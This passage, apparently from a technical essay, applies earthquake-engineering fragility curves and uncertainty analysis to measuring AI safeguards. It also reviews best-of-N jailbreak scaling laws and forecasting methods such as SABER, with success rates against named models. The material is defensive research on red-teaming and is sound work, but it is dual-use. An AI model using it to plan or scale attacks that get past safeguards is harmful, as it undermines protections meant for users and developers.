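If U were known, the median capacity would be AU and the failure curve would be Φ(ln(a/(AU))/bR). Changing U slides this curve to the left or right on a logarithmic axis without changing its steepness. The result is a family of curves, one for each level of confidence Q. To find the curve for confidence Q, one uses the value that U exceeds with probability Q, which is exp(−bU z_Q). The number z_Q is the normal quantile, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability Q. Substituting this value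 gives

P_Q(failure | a) = Φ([ln(a/A) + bU z_Q]/bR)

If the assumptions are right, the tester can be Q confident that the true probability of failure is no higher than this.

Take A = $100, bR = 1.0 and bU = 0.5, which are invented values for an imaginary safeguard. For an attacker who spends $20, the formula gives the following results:

- The median curve (Q = 50%, z_Q = 0) gives Φ(−1.61), or about 5%.
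- The 95% confidence curve (z_Q = 1.645) gives Φ(−1.61 + 0.82), or about 22%.
- The 5% confidence curve (z_Q = −1.645) gives Φ(−1.61 − 0.82), or about 0.8%.

The safeguard's chance of failing is therefore between 0.8% and 22% at $20, and between 21% and 79% at $100, both with 90% confidence.

Analysts who need one number can average over the possible values of U. The logarithms of R and U are independent normal variables, so their variances add, and the average is a lognormal curve with a larger dispersion:

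P(failure | a) = Φ(ln(a/A)/bC), where bC = √(bR² + bU²)

Engineers call bC the composite uncertainty. In the example it is √1.25, or about 1.12, and the composite curve gives a 7.5% probability of failure at $20. This is higher than the 5.4% on the median curve because errors in the two directions don't cancel out. If ln U is one standard deviation below zero, the probability rises to 13.4%, but if ln U is one standard deviation above zero, the probability falls only to 1.7%. The average of these two is 7.6%.

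### A capacity with a safety margin

Nuclear engineers often want to know what level of shaking a plant will almost certainly survive. They call this the HCLPF capacity, for "high confidence of low probability of failure", and define it as the intensity at which they have 95% confidence that the probability of failure is at most 5%. *An overview of seismic margin assessments for nuclear power plants*, by Kennedy, Campbell and Kassawara, explains its purpose. Operators had to show that existing plants could withstand earthquakes somewhat larger than those they were designed for, and to find the weakest components. A full risk assessment would have done both, but at greater cost.

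The formula follows from the family of curves. Setting the 95% confidence curve equal to 5% means that the expression inside Φ must equal −1.645:

[ln(a/A) + 1.645 bU]/bR = −1.645

Solving for a gives

HCLPF = A exp(−1.645(bR + bU))

For the imaginary safeguard, this is 100 × exp(−2.47), or about $8.50, less than a tenth of the $100 median capacity. A developer could describe the safeguard as very likely to withstand an $8.50 attack, even though an attacker with $100 would have an even chance of breaking it.

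Documents from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describe a shortcut that approximates the HCLPF by the capacity with a 1% probability of failure on the composite curve, A exp(−2.33 bC). The two formulas agree almost exactly when bR and bU are equal. In the example they differ a little, and the shortcut gives about $7.40. They differ more when one kind of uncertainty dominates. With bR = 1.0 and bU = 0, the original formula gives about $19 and the shortcut about $10, because the original formula then corresponds to a 5% chance of failure and the shortcut to 1%.

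Many engineers work in the opposite direction, from the 1% capacity to the median. Salmon and Whittaker say most design engineers are uncomfortable estimating medians and uncertainties. The regulator's documents describe a hybrid method in which engineers first calculate the 1% capacity with deliberately cautious rules, then use generic dispersions to work out the median. Salmon and Whittaker give a composite dispersion of 0.3 to 0.5 for power plant components.

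Testers of AI safeguards have no generic values of this kind, and those from power plants would probably mislead them. Suppose a tester correctly finds a 1% capacity of $7.40 but borrows a dispersion of 0.4. The estimated median would be about $19 instead of the true $100. The tester would then expect nearly every $50 attack to succeed, although about 27% would in the example.

### Sources of uncertainty for an AI safeguard

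Applying the dispersions bR and bU to AI safeguards is an analogy. The AI results described so far give attack success rates and curves over attempts or computation, but no values for bR or bU. A tester would have to decide which sources of uncertainty belong in each.

Three sources of variation usually belong in bR. Language models generate their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Many automated attacks also make random choices, such as which words to edit. Finally, some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. If the tester wants the probability of failure for a request drawn at random from a specified set, all this variation is part of the quantity being estimated. More tests will measure it better but won't reduce it. Random sampling and request difficulty have different effects when the attacker repeats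 an attempt, so a model of repeated attempts has to separate them.

Several other sources of uncertainty belong in bU. Slides from the NRC divide epistemic uncertainty in power plants into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty, and the same division works for safeguards. Parameter uncertainty comes from having few tests, which makes the estimates of A and b imprecise. Model uncertainty includes doubt about the shape of the curve. Completeness uncertainty covers whatever the analysis leaves out, knowingly or not. For a safeguard, the main omission is attacks that nobody has tried. Judge error is also epistemic, because careful human reading of the responses could reduce it, though it doesn't fit neatly into one of the three categories.

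More tests of the same kind reduce only the first of these. If n tests each reveal one capacity, the estimated log median has a chance error of bR/√n. With bR = 1.0, that error is 0.5 after four tests and 0.1 after a hundred. Suppose that judge error and doubt about the curve's shape contribute another 0.4. Independent contributions add as squares, so after a hundred tests bU is √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.41. Unlimited testing would reduce it only to 0.40.

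*Safe AI* by Rueß and Burton (2022) gives a similar list of sources of uncertainty for AI systems in general, with automatic emergency braking in cars as its main example. The list includes incomplete training data, random steps in the learning process, and surroundings that nobody can fully specify in advance. It also includes conditions that designers did not know about and perhaps could not have known about. A car meets such conditions by accident, but an attacker looks for them, so untried attacks deserve more weight in a safeguard's bU than their rarity in tests suggests.

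Untried attacks are difficult to include in bU, because the formula assumes that errors in the median follow a bell curve and nobody has data on how far undiscovered attacks would lower the median. An alternative is to set limits without assigning probabilities within them. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describe one such method, the probability box, which places an upper and a lower bound around the curve. If a tester will say only that the median lies between $50 and $200, and bR is 1.0, the probability of failure at $20 lies between 1% and 18%. Li and colleagues note that the box does not show which values inside it are more plausible and has no built-in way to incorporate new data. To incorporate new data, they recommend models with two layers of probability, which have the same structure as R and U.

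Neither method accounts for attacks outside the tester's assumptions. A "95% confidence" curve includes only the errors that someone has put into bU, so an HCLPF of $8.50 is wrong if a new trick defeats the safeguard for $1.

### The dispute over the distinction

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the formulas suggest. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller does not. The same source of uncertainty can therefore change category when the model changes. A lecture by Chabridon (2020) likewise describes the distinction as depending more on the analyst's choice than on nature.

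The random sampling of a model's outputs shows how the two kinds of uncertainty can overlap. The computer produces its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Somebody who knew the seed and the exact state of the system could in principle predict each response, so the randomness is ignorance of the seed. A tester still treats it as chance because neither the developer nor the attacker will normally know the seed. Kennedy and colleagues' lists have a similar overlap, since the properties of materials appear under both bR and bU. Part of bR, which they regarded as irreducible, came from describing each earthquake only by its peak acceleration, and a better intensity measure can reduce that part.

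Li and colleagues describe the distinction differently. They call aleatory uncertainty a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty a property of the observer, and they warn that mixing the two can seriously bias an analysis. An analyst can heed this warning without settling the philosophical question, by keeping the two apart within a chosen model, even if the choice of model is partly arbitrary.

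The practical objection is that an arbitrary choice can change a decision. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies review of guidance on estimating earthquake hazards, gives an example. An analyst who knows little about the faults in a region can treat earthquakes as striking at random across it, or can model an unknown number of faults in unknown positions. The two models give about the same average hazard, but the one with faults has far more epistemic uncertainty, so its confidence curves, including the median, are very different.

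The imaginary safeguard shows how much the division between bR and bU can matter. Suppose testers agree on the total uncertainty but divide it differently. Some treat an attacker's skill as a random draw from a population of attackers, so they count it in bR. Others are worried about one particular group and treat its skill as an unknown fact, so they count it in bU. All the rows below have A = $100 and a composite dispersion of 1.12.

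| bR | bU | Median curve at $20 | 5% to 95% band at $20 | Composite curve at $20 | HCLPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12 | 0 | 7.5% | no band | 7.5% | $15.90 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 5.4% | 0.8% to 22% | 7.5% | $8.50 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 2.1% | 0.01% to 35% | 7.5% | $7.40 |

The composite curve is the same in every row, but relabelling alone more than doubles the HCLPF between the last row and the first. Under a rule that a safeguard must have an HCLPF of at least $10, one tester's safeguard would pass and another's would fail on the same evidence. Under a rule based on the composite curve or the 1% shortcut, both would get the same result. A report from PNNL, a US government laboratory, mentions the view that an ambiguous label doesn't matter as long as it does not affect what decision-makers learn from a study. By that standard, the label matters for the HCLPF but not for the composite curve.

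The National Academies panel gives another reason to prefer averages. A rational person should bet the same amount on a coin before the toss, when the uncertainty is aleatory, as after the coin has landed but is still covered, when the uncertainty is epistemic. The panel concludes that if no new information will arrive, decisions should depend only on the average hazard.

The distinction matters again when new information arrives, as it often does. The panel considers a building that meets today's safety rules but may fall short of them when scientists revise their estimate of the hazard. Strengthening a finished building is expensive, while a downward revision saves its owner little. An owner who expects large revisions has good reason to build more strongly from the start. Developers of AI systems face a similar imbalance if a new estimate would force them to withdraw a product or rebuild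 its filters. For them, a failure probability of 7.5% that may later be revised to 22% is worse than one that will stay at 7.5%. The panel adds that only the uncertainty that future evidence might resolve matters here, and this can be much less than the total epistemic uncertainty.

### Unknowns that all attempts share

Epistemic uncertainty can also make events depend on each other, a consequence Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider more important. An example with two safeguards shows how.

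Each attempt on safeguard X has a known 1% chance of success, independent of the other attempts. The probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The chance of success per attempt on safeguard Y is either 0% or 2%. The tester does not know which and considers them equally likely. The average chance is again 1%, so the two safeguards are equally risky if the attacker tries once. Over 100 attempts, Y never fails if the chance is 0%, and fails with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, if the chance is 2%. Y's overall probability of failure is half of 87%, or 43%.

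The figures differ because all the attempts on Y depend on the same unknown, while each attempt on X is a separate chance for the attacker. If Y happens to be the perfect safeguard, all hundred attempts fail. A tester who reports only "1% per attempt" for Y and applies the usual formula will overestimate the risk from a persistent attacker by 20 percentage points.

This is consistent with the argument about the coin. Someone who cares only whether Y fails within 100 attempts can decide using the single figure of 43%, but calculating that figure requires knowing which part of the uncertainty is common to all the attempts.

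The lognormal curve works in the same way. Suppose ten attackers each spend $20 on the imaginary safeguard with bR = 1.0 and bU = 0.5. The composite curve gives each a 7.5% chance of success. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.925^10, or 54%. But U is the same for all ten and only R varies independently between them, so the chance that at least one succeeds, averaged over the possible values of U, is about 45%.

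When a safeguard has several layers, uncertainty shared between them raises the probability of failure instead of lowering it. Suppose an attack must pass two filters, each of which lets through 10% of attacks. If both rates are known and the filters act independently, 1% of attacks pass both. Now suppose both filters rely on the same untested idea, which is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each filter lets through no attacks if the idea is right and 20% if it is wrong, so the average is still 10%. But the probability that an attack passes both is now half of 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%, twice the earlier figure.

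Testing can also improve the estimate for Y but not for X. After a hundred failed attempts on X, the next attempt still has a 1% chance of success. A hundred failed attempts on Y reduce the probability that it is the weaker version from 50% to about 12%, so the next attempt has only about a 0.2% chance of success. A single success would prove that Y is the weaker version and raise the estimated chance per attempt from its initial 1% to 2%.

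## How failure grows with repeated attempts

When an attacker repeats a harmful request, its difficulty stays the same from the first attempt to the hundredth, much as every attempt on safeguard Y had the same unknown chance of success. Because requests differ in difficulty, the average success rate over many requests rises more slowly with repeated attempts than a single-attempt rate would suggest.

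If each attempt at a single request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. With p = 9.1%, the chance that every attempt fails is 39% after 10 attempts and less than 0.01% after 100.

### Requests of unequal difficulty

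Suppose instead that half the requests succeed on 18.2% of attempts and the other half never succeed. The average single-attempt rate is still 9.1%, but the attack success rate can't rise above 50%. In general, the tester has to average the chance of failure over the requests:

ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − p)^N]

Here E means the average over requests. For any N above 1, ASR@N is lower when rates differ between requests than when every request has the same average rate, because (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p.

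To get a formula for the curve, one needs a distribution for p. A common choice is the Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has a density proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

The beta distribution has mean α/(α + β). The parameter α controls how many requests have rates close to zero, and β controls how many have rates close to one. When α is below 1, the density rises steeply as the rate approaches zero, so a sizeable group of requests is very hard for the attacker.

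Multiplying this density by (1 − p)^N only changes β into β + N, so the average has an exact solution:

E[(1 − p)^N] = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole; for a whole number n, Γ(n) = (n − 1)!. When N is large, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), which leaves a power law:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations. With these values, the mean single-attempt rate is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%, and the first bracket is 1.69. Every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unbroken requests by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.40.

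| Attempts | Equal requests | Beta(0.4, 4), exact | Beta(0.4, 4), power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 40.7% | 32.7% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 89.4% | 89.3% |

The power law's estimate is too low at 10 attempts but accurate from about 100. Feng and colleagues correct it for small N by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which raises the estimate for 10 attempts to 40.7%.

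The climb is slow because of selection. Each request's difficulty stays the same, but the easy ones succeed early, so the remaining ones are mostly hard. After j failed attempts on a request, the chance that the next one succeeds is α/(α + β + j). In the example, this chance is 9.1% on the first attempt, 2.8% after 10 failed attempts and 0.4% after 100.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same formula and expresses the differences in difficulty between requests as a correlation between attempts on the same request, ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). If ρ is 0, all requests are equally hard, and if it is close to 1, the first attempt on a request nearly determines the outcome of all the others. In the example ρ is 0.19. Raising it to 0.5 while keeping the mean at 9.1% would cut ASR@100 from 74% to about 38%. Two safeguards with the same single-attempt rate can therefore offer very different protection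 against a persistent attacker.

The curve also depends on what the attacker repeats. An attacker who chooses a new request at random for each attempt, and accepts any success, doesn't spend every attempt on a request that may be hard. Feng and colleagues show that the formula for equal requests then applies, with p equal to the mean rate. A hundred attempts spread over randomly chosen requests would have a 99.99% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 74% for a hundred attempts on one randomly chosen request.

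### The origin of the power law

Researchers observed the power law before they could explain it. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes and colleagues studied an attacker who makes small random changes to a prompt and keeps trying until one version works. They found that, for most models, the average success rate followed

−ln(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model and on whether the prompt is text, an image or audio. When ASR@N is close to 100%, −ln(ASR@N) is nearly equal to 1 − ASR@N, so this is almost the same curve as the Beta formula, with b in place of α.

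The power law was puzzling because, if attempts on one request are independent, the chance that they all fail should shrink exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) separately plotted each of the 159 HarmBench requests in Hughes and colleagues' data. Each request followed an exponential curve, and only the average across requests followed a power law.

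They attribute this to the number of very hard requests. After N attempts, most requests with a per-attempt success rate well above 1/N have been broken, while most with a rate well below 1/N have not. So the share still unbroken is roughly the share with rates below 1/N. In the Beta example, about 30% of requests have a rate below 1%, and 26% are still unbroken after 100 attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of single-attempt rates behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. They also prove the converse under mild conditions. The Beta distribution has this property with b = α, but so do other distributions. The shape of the distribution away from zero affects the height of the curve but not its exponent.

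The theorem also explains why Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, was an exception. The success rate against it rose faster than any power law. The attack broke every request within the number of attempts allowed, so the data had no group of extremely hard requests to slow the rise in the average.

To predict the exponent, a tester needs to estimate success rates too small to measure directly. With 100 attempts per request, a request that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will usually look the same as one that never succeeds. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution of success rates across requests, which must put the right share of requests in the range too low to measure. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold compared with fitting a straight line to the success rates on logarithmic axes.

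### Forecasting with SABER

Feng and colleagues turned the Beta model into a forecasting method called SABER, for "scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk". The tester makes n attempts on each of K requests and records kᵢ, the number of successes on request i. SABER uses these counts to forecast ASR@N for an N much larger than n.

The first step is to estimate α and β. A simple approach would be to calculate the observed rate kᵢ/n for each request and fit a Beta distribution to those rates. This treats each observed rate as exact, which is a poor assumption when n is small. SABER fits the counts instead. If p has a Beta distribution, the probability of k successes in n attempts is

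P(k) = C(n, k) × B(k+α, n−k+β)/B(α, β)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x+y). P(k) is the beta-binomial distribution. The tester adds up ln P(kᵢ) over all requests and numerically finds the α and β that maximize the sum. A request with no successes then counts as evidence of a low rate rather than proof that the rate is zero. The method also works when some requests get more attempts than others.

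The second step is the forecast. The plug-in estimator puts the fitted values into the power law:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The anchored estimator starts from the success rate measured at n attempts and uses only α to extend it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

In the example, 26.4% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts. The forecast share broken after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.264 × 0.1^0.4, or 89.5%. The anchored version was usually more accurate in tests because the measured rate partly corrects for a distribution that isn't a Beta. The plug-in version did better for a modest N when requests had unequal numbers of attempts.

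The third step is to calculate a confidence interval for the forecast. The tester calculates the standard error of α, uses it to set upper and lower limits for α, and puts those limits into the anchored formula. If the standard error were 0.05, the 95% limits for α would be about 0.30 and 0.50, and the forecast would range from about 87% to 92%. This interval understates the total uncertainty because it leaves out error in the measured ASR@n and the possibility that the Beta distribution is wrong.

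SABER can also answer the inverse question of how many attempts it takes to reach a target success rate τ:

N ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α)

For a target of 95%, the example gives about 6,400 attempts. This number is very sensitive to α. An α of 0.45 would give about 4,000 attempts and an α of 0.35 about 11,600, although both are within one standard error of 0.4 in the illustration above. The formula from Feng and colleagues implies that a small α increases the required number of attempts, because it means many requests are very hard. However, they write that a small α makes risk grow quickly and keeps the required number of attempts modest.

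They checked the inverse formula on three cases, using 200 attempts per request to predict how many attempts it would take for the success rate to reach 95%. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197, and the true values were 484, 320 and 223. These are fairly easy cases, since the true values were at most two and a half times the number of attempts already made.

### Accuracy of the forecasts

The main test used the same list of 159 HarmBench requests. Feng and colleagues tested all twelve combinations of three automated attackers, two target models and two judges. One attacker made random edits to the text, another added text written by a specially trained model, and the third used a reasoning model to rewrite the request. The targets were GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request, enough to calculate the true ASR@1000 accurately. They then drew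 100 of those attempts at random for each request, forecast ASR@1000 from them, and repeated this five times.

The anchored forecasts missed the true value by 1.66 percentage points on average. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the errors listed for the twelve combinations average 1.66.) The naive estimate, which missed by 12.04 points, treats the observed rate for each request, kᵢ/n, as the true rate and averages 1 − (1 − kᵢ/n)^N.

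The naive estimate is too low mainly because it assigns a rate of zero to every request with no observed success. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% per attempt has a 61% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts. Its estimated rate would then be zero, although it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, 26% of requests would show no success in 100 attempts, so the naive forecast for 1,000 attempts would be about 74% instead of 89%.

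Requests with some successes add to the bias. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^N bends downwards as p grows, so overestimating a rate raises the result by less than underestimating it lowers the result. An unbiased formula exists for an N no larger than n. If c of the n attempts succeeded, the chance that N of them chosen at random include a success is

1 − C(n−c, N)/C(n, N)

With 2 successes in 100 attempts, this estimator gives 19.1% for N = 10, compared with 18.3% from the naive formula. This estimator can't be used to forecast beyond the number of attempts already made, so SABER relies on an assumption about the distribution.

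SABER's errors averaged 1.66 points but varied across the twelve combinations. In six of them the true ASR@1000 was above 97%, which left little room for error. The largest error was for random edits against GPT-4.1-mini with a language model as judge, where SABER predicted 82.5%, the naive estimate was 67.0%, and the true value was 88.6%. SABER's forecast was too low in nine combinations and too high in two, so any error is likely to make a safeguard look slightly better than it is.

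More attempts per request made the forecasts more accurate, but with diminishing returns. Raising n from 50 to 200 reduced the average error of the anchored forecast for 1,000 attempts from 2.3 to 1.3 points. A tester with a fixed budget often gains more by adding requests than by making more attempts on each. In a simulation with α = 0.4, β = 4 and 10,000 total attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about 1,000 requests and 10 attempts on each. On the real data, the average error was 2.98 points for 80 requests with 10 attempts each, 3.46 for 40 requests with 20, and 3.42 for 159 requests with 5.

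The test provides little evidence about strongly protected systems. GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B are small models by current standards, and Feng and colleagues left out more expensive frontier models to limit costs. The fitted values of α and β imply mean single-attempt success rates between about 3% and 68%. At the 0.2% rate reported for single prompt injections against Claude Opus 5, most requests would show no success in 100 attempts, and the estimate of α would depend on a few successes.

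### Requests that may never succeed

The Beta distribution has no requests with a rate of exactly zero, so its curve always approaches 100% as N grows. Some requests may be impossible to get answered with a given attack, for instance because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests never succeeds and the rest follow a Beta distribution:

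ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × [1 − (Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)) × N^(−α)]

The curve now levels off at 1 − π. Statisticians call such a distribution zero-inflated.

The ordinary Beta distribution passed statistical checks for nine of the twelve combinations, failed for two and was borderline for one. In the problem cases, more requests had rates near 0 or 1 than the fitted distribution predicted.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a more serious version of this problem in *Depth, Not Breadth*. In their data, some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, and a long tail of others succeeded rarely. They fitted a zero-inflated Beta distribution to 100 attempts per request on three open models. The fitted curves gave success rates of 55%, 19% and 9% at 100 attempts, but the measured rates were 67%, 22% and 15%. Even the forecasts for 1,000 attempts (64.5%, 21.5% and 14.4%) were below the rates measured at 100,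 so the researchers drew no conclusion about larger numbers of attempts.

This is good evidence that the Beta shape can fail, but it isn't a direct test of SABER. Zhang and colleagues chose the parameters by the method of moments, which matches averages and variances, whereas SABER maximizes the beta-binomial likelihood. SABER's anchored forecast also starts from the measured rate, so it must match that rate. But α determines the rest of the forecast, and anchoring doesn't guarantee that α is right.

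Gray Swan reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. These figures show how hard it is to distinguish cases where attacks never succeed from cases where they rarely do. A Beta distribution that matches the first two figures predicts about 85% at a hundred attempts, which is much too high. A model in which 37% of cases never succeed and all the others succeed on 7.5% of attempts gives 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the published figures, and implies that further attempts would achieve nothing.

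But the 37% might have a success rate of 0.01% per attempt instead of zero. The predictions for up to a hundred attempts would hardly change, while the success rate at 10,000 attempts would rise from 63% to about 86%.

### A crossover to exponential growth

Other researchers argue that the power law is too slow, at least when the attack is strong compared with the model's safety training. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, compared repeated sampling of unmodified requests with repeated sampling after an attack had altered the prompt. They tested models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Without the alteration, the share of unbroken requests fell as a power law. With it, the share often fell much faster, which they describe with an extra exponential factor:

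1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

Whether μ is zero depends on the hardest requests. Let r be the lowest single-attempt success rate that any request can have, so that μ = −ln(1 − r). If some requests have rates arbitrarily close to zero, then r and μ are both zero and the power law continues indefinitely. If r is 1%, the exponential factor is 0.99^N. After 100 attempts, the unbroken share is then 37% of what the power law alone would give, and after 1,000 it is less than 0.01% of it.

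On a graph of ln(−ln ASR@N) against ln N, a power law gives a straight line, and an exponential factor bends the line sharply downwards. The line for Llama-3.2-3B bent this way under attack, while the line for an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed nearly straight. In a summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Halder and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training.

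This explanation agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, where the success rate also rose faster than a power law. In both cases, none of the tested requests had an extremely low success rate. It is unclear whether such requests don't exist or the list of test requests was too short to include any.

### A drifting exponent

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues for the second answer and rejects the fixed exponent. The argument uses a model from the physics of glass, where a particle must cross an energy barrier to escape from a trap. Each request has a barrier, and its success rate falls exponentially with the barrier's height. If barrier heights follow a bell curve, the logarithms of the success rates do too, so the rates have a lognormal distribution.

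A lognormal distribution has fewer extremely low rates than a Beta distribution. As N grows, fewer very hard requests remain, so the share of unbroken requests falls more and more steeply on logarithmic axes. The curve still resembles a power law over a limited range of N, but its exponent slowly increases.

This brings the analysis back to the lognormal failure curve used by engineers. A request with success rate p takes about 1/p attempts on average, so lognormal rates imply lognormal average capacities. Chance adds further scatter, because the number of attempts before the first success varies even when p is fixed. For small p, the logarithm of that number has a standard deviation of about 1.28. If σ is the standard deviation of ln p across requests, the total dispersion is

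b = √(σ² + 1.28²)

For the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli's fit gives a σ of 1.76, which makes b about 2.2. This is one of the few estimates of bR for an AI model, but it covers only one attack and one judge's definition of success. The resulting curve is only roughly lognormal because the chance part of the scatter doesn't follow a bell curve.

Biroli tested the model on 400 requests and two Qwen models, using 100 random variations of each request and 300 responses to each variation. Variations and responses have to be counted separately because repeated responses to one variation share its weaknesses, so at some point further responses add less than new variations would. Biroli then used the fitted curves to predict the results of a separate test with up to 10,000 variations and one response to each. Predictions of the share of unbroken requests were off by an average factor of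 about 1.2 for Biroli's model on both Qwen models, and by about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model. On the smaller Qwen model, Biroli's model and the Beta model were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

The exponent measured in this test rose from about 0.1 at 2 attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. The early rise is consistent with the Beta model, whose exact curve starts out flatter than its power law. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, the exponent rises from about 0.14 at 2 attempts to 0.39 at 100 and then stays close to 0.4, but Biroli found no such plateau.

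Biroli attributes the exponential crossover to testing a limited number of requests. Any such list has a hardest request, with success rate p_min. Once N is well above 1/p_min, that request accounts for most of the remaining chance that the attack fails, which then falls exponentially even if harder requests exist outside the list. When Biroli took random subsets of the 400 requests, the crossover came later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

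The size of the effect depends on how success rates are distributed across requests. For the smaller Qwen model with a lenient judge, the hardest of the 400 requests had a success rate of about 1%, so the crossover began at around 100 attempts. If the rates followed Beta(0.4, 4), the hardest of 400 requests would typically succeed about 6 times in 100 million attempts, and the crossover would begin only after about 16 million attempts. A short list therefore produces an early crossover only if very hard requests are already rare.

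The labels are an important weakness in Biroli's results. The main judge, an automated classifier, marked 4.4% of responses as unsafe, but people who checked a sample without knowing its verdicts found only 14% of the flagged responses harmful. The figure was 79% for a second, stricter classifier. The lognormal model still forecast better than the Beta model when Biroli repeated the analysis with the stricter labels. The experiments also used only open models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside user of a commercial system can't do.

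### Data that could settle the dispute

Success rates for up to 100 attempts aren't enough to determine how failure grows beyond that, because very different distributions can produce similar rates over that range. The table gives four invented examples with nearly the same ASR@10 and ASR@100.

| Distribution of single-attempt rates | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
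| Beta(0.4, 4) | 9% | 41% | 74% | 89% | 96% |
| Lognormal, median 3%, σ = 2.33 | 13% | 40% | 73% | 94% | 99% |
| 20% of requests never succeed, the rest follow a Beta | 7% | 41% | 74% | 79% | 80% |
| No request has a rate below 0.2% | 10% | 41% | 74% | 98% | over 99.99% |

Depending on the distribution, a forecast of ASR@1000 could be anywhere from 79% to 98%, a much wider range than SABER's confidence interval of 87% to 92% in the earlier example. The distributions differ somewhat in their single-attempt rates, and the complete counts for each request would help to tell them apart. But those counts are most informative about requests with rates above 1%, while the forecast depends on those with rates below 1%.

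Testers would need many more attempts on many more requests. After 10,000 attempts per request, 4.2% of requests would remain unbroken under the Beta distribution in the table and 0.7% under the lognormal. With 159 requests, that is about seven compared with one, a difference that chance could make hard to detect. With 1,000 requests, it is about 42 compared with seven. If testers stopped working on each request after its first success, they would need an average of about 700 attempts per request under the Beta distribution instead of 10,000, but they would learn less about the easy requests.

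Testers should also vary the number of requests. If the exponential crossover comes later whenever they add requests from the same source, the length of the list causes it, as Biroli argues. If the crossover stays at the same number of attempts, even the hardest requests probably have a minimum success rate, as Halder and colleagues suppose. It is harder to confirm that some requests never succeed, because 10,000 failures are also consistent with a very low success rate.

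Accurate labels matter more in this test than in an ordinary one. A judge that wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless responses as harmful gives every request an apparent success rate of at least 0.1%. After 1,000 attempts, 63% of requests that never produce a harmful response would still have at least one recorded success, and the curve would show an exponential crossover caused entirely by the judge's errors. Human reviewers should therefore check the first recorded success on each of the hardest requests.

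Finally, researchers should fit the competing formulas to the same early attempts and make their forecasts before anyone sees the later attempts. Biroli's comparison comes closest to this, but it covers two small models. Repeating it on a well-protected commercial system would be more informative, if each attempt is a fresh random draw. None of these formulas describes an attacker who learns from earlier failures.

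## Fitting a failure curve to limited tests

Even when attackers learn as they go, a tester can estimate a failure curve by running attacks at several levels of effort, measured in money or hours, and fitting a lognormal curve to the results. Earthquake engineers have standard methods for this, including some for fewer than a hundred tests.

### Pass or fail at several budgets

Suppose a tester gives an attacker a fixed budget for each request and records only whether the safeguard failed before the money ran out. In the invented results below, the tester used 40 different requests at each budget, 200 in total. The last two columns show curves fitted to the results.

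| Budget | Failures out of 40 | Observed rate | Probit curve | Logit curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | not tested | – | 0.002% | 0.07% |
| $1 | 0 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| $3 | 1 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| $10 | 4 | 10% | 10.3% | 9.7% |
| $30 | 12 | 30% | 28.0% | 26.5% |
| $100 | 22 | 55% | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| $1,000 | not tested | – | 94% | 95% |

The probit curve is the lognormal failure curve written as a straight line inside Φ. With x for the budget in dollars,

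P(failure | x) = Φ(u + v ln x)

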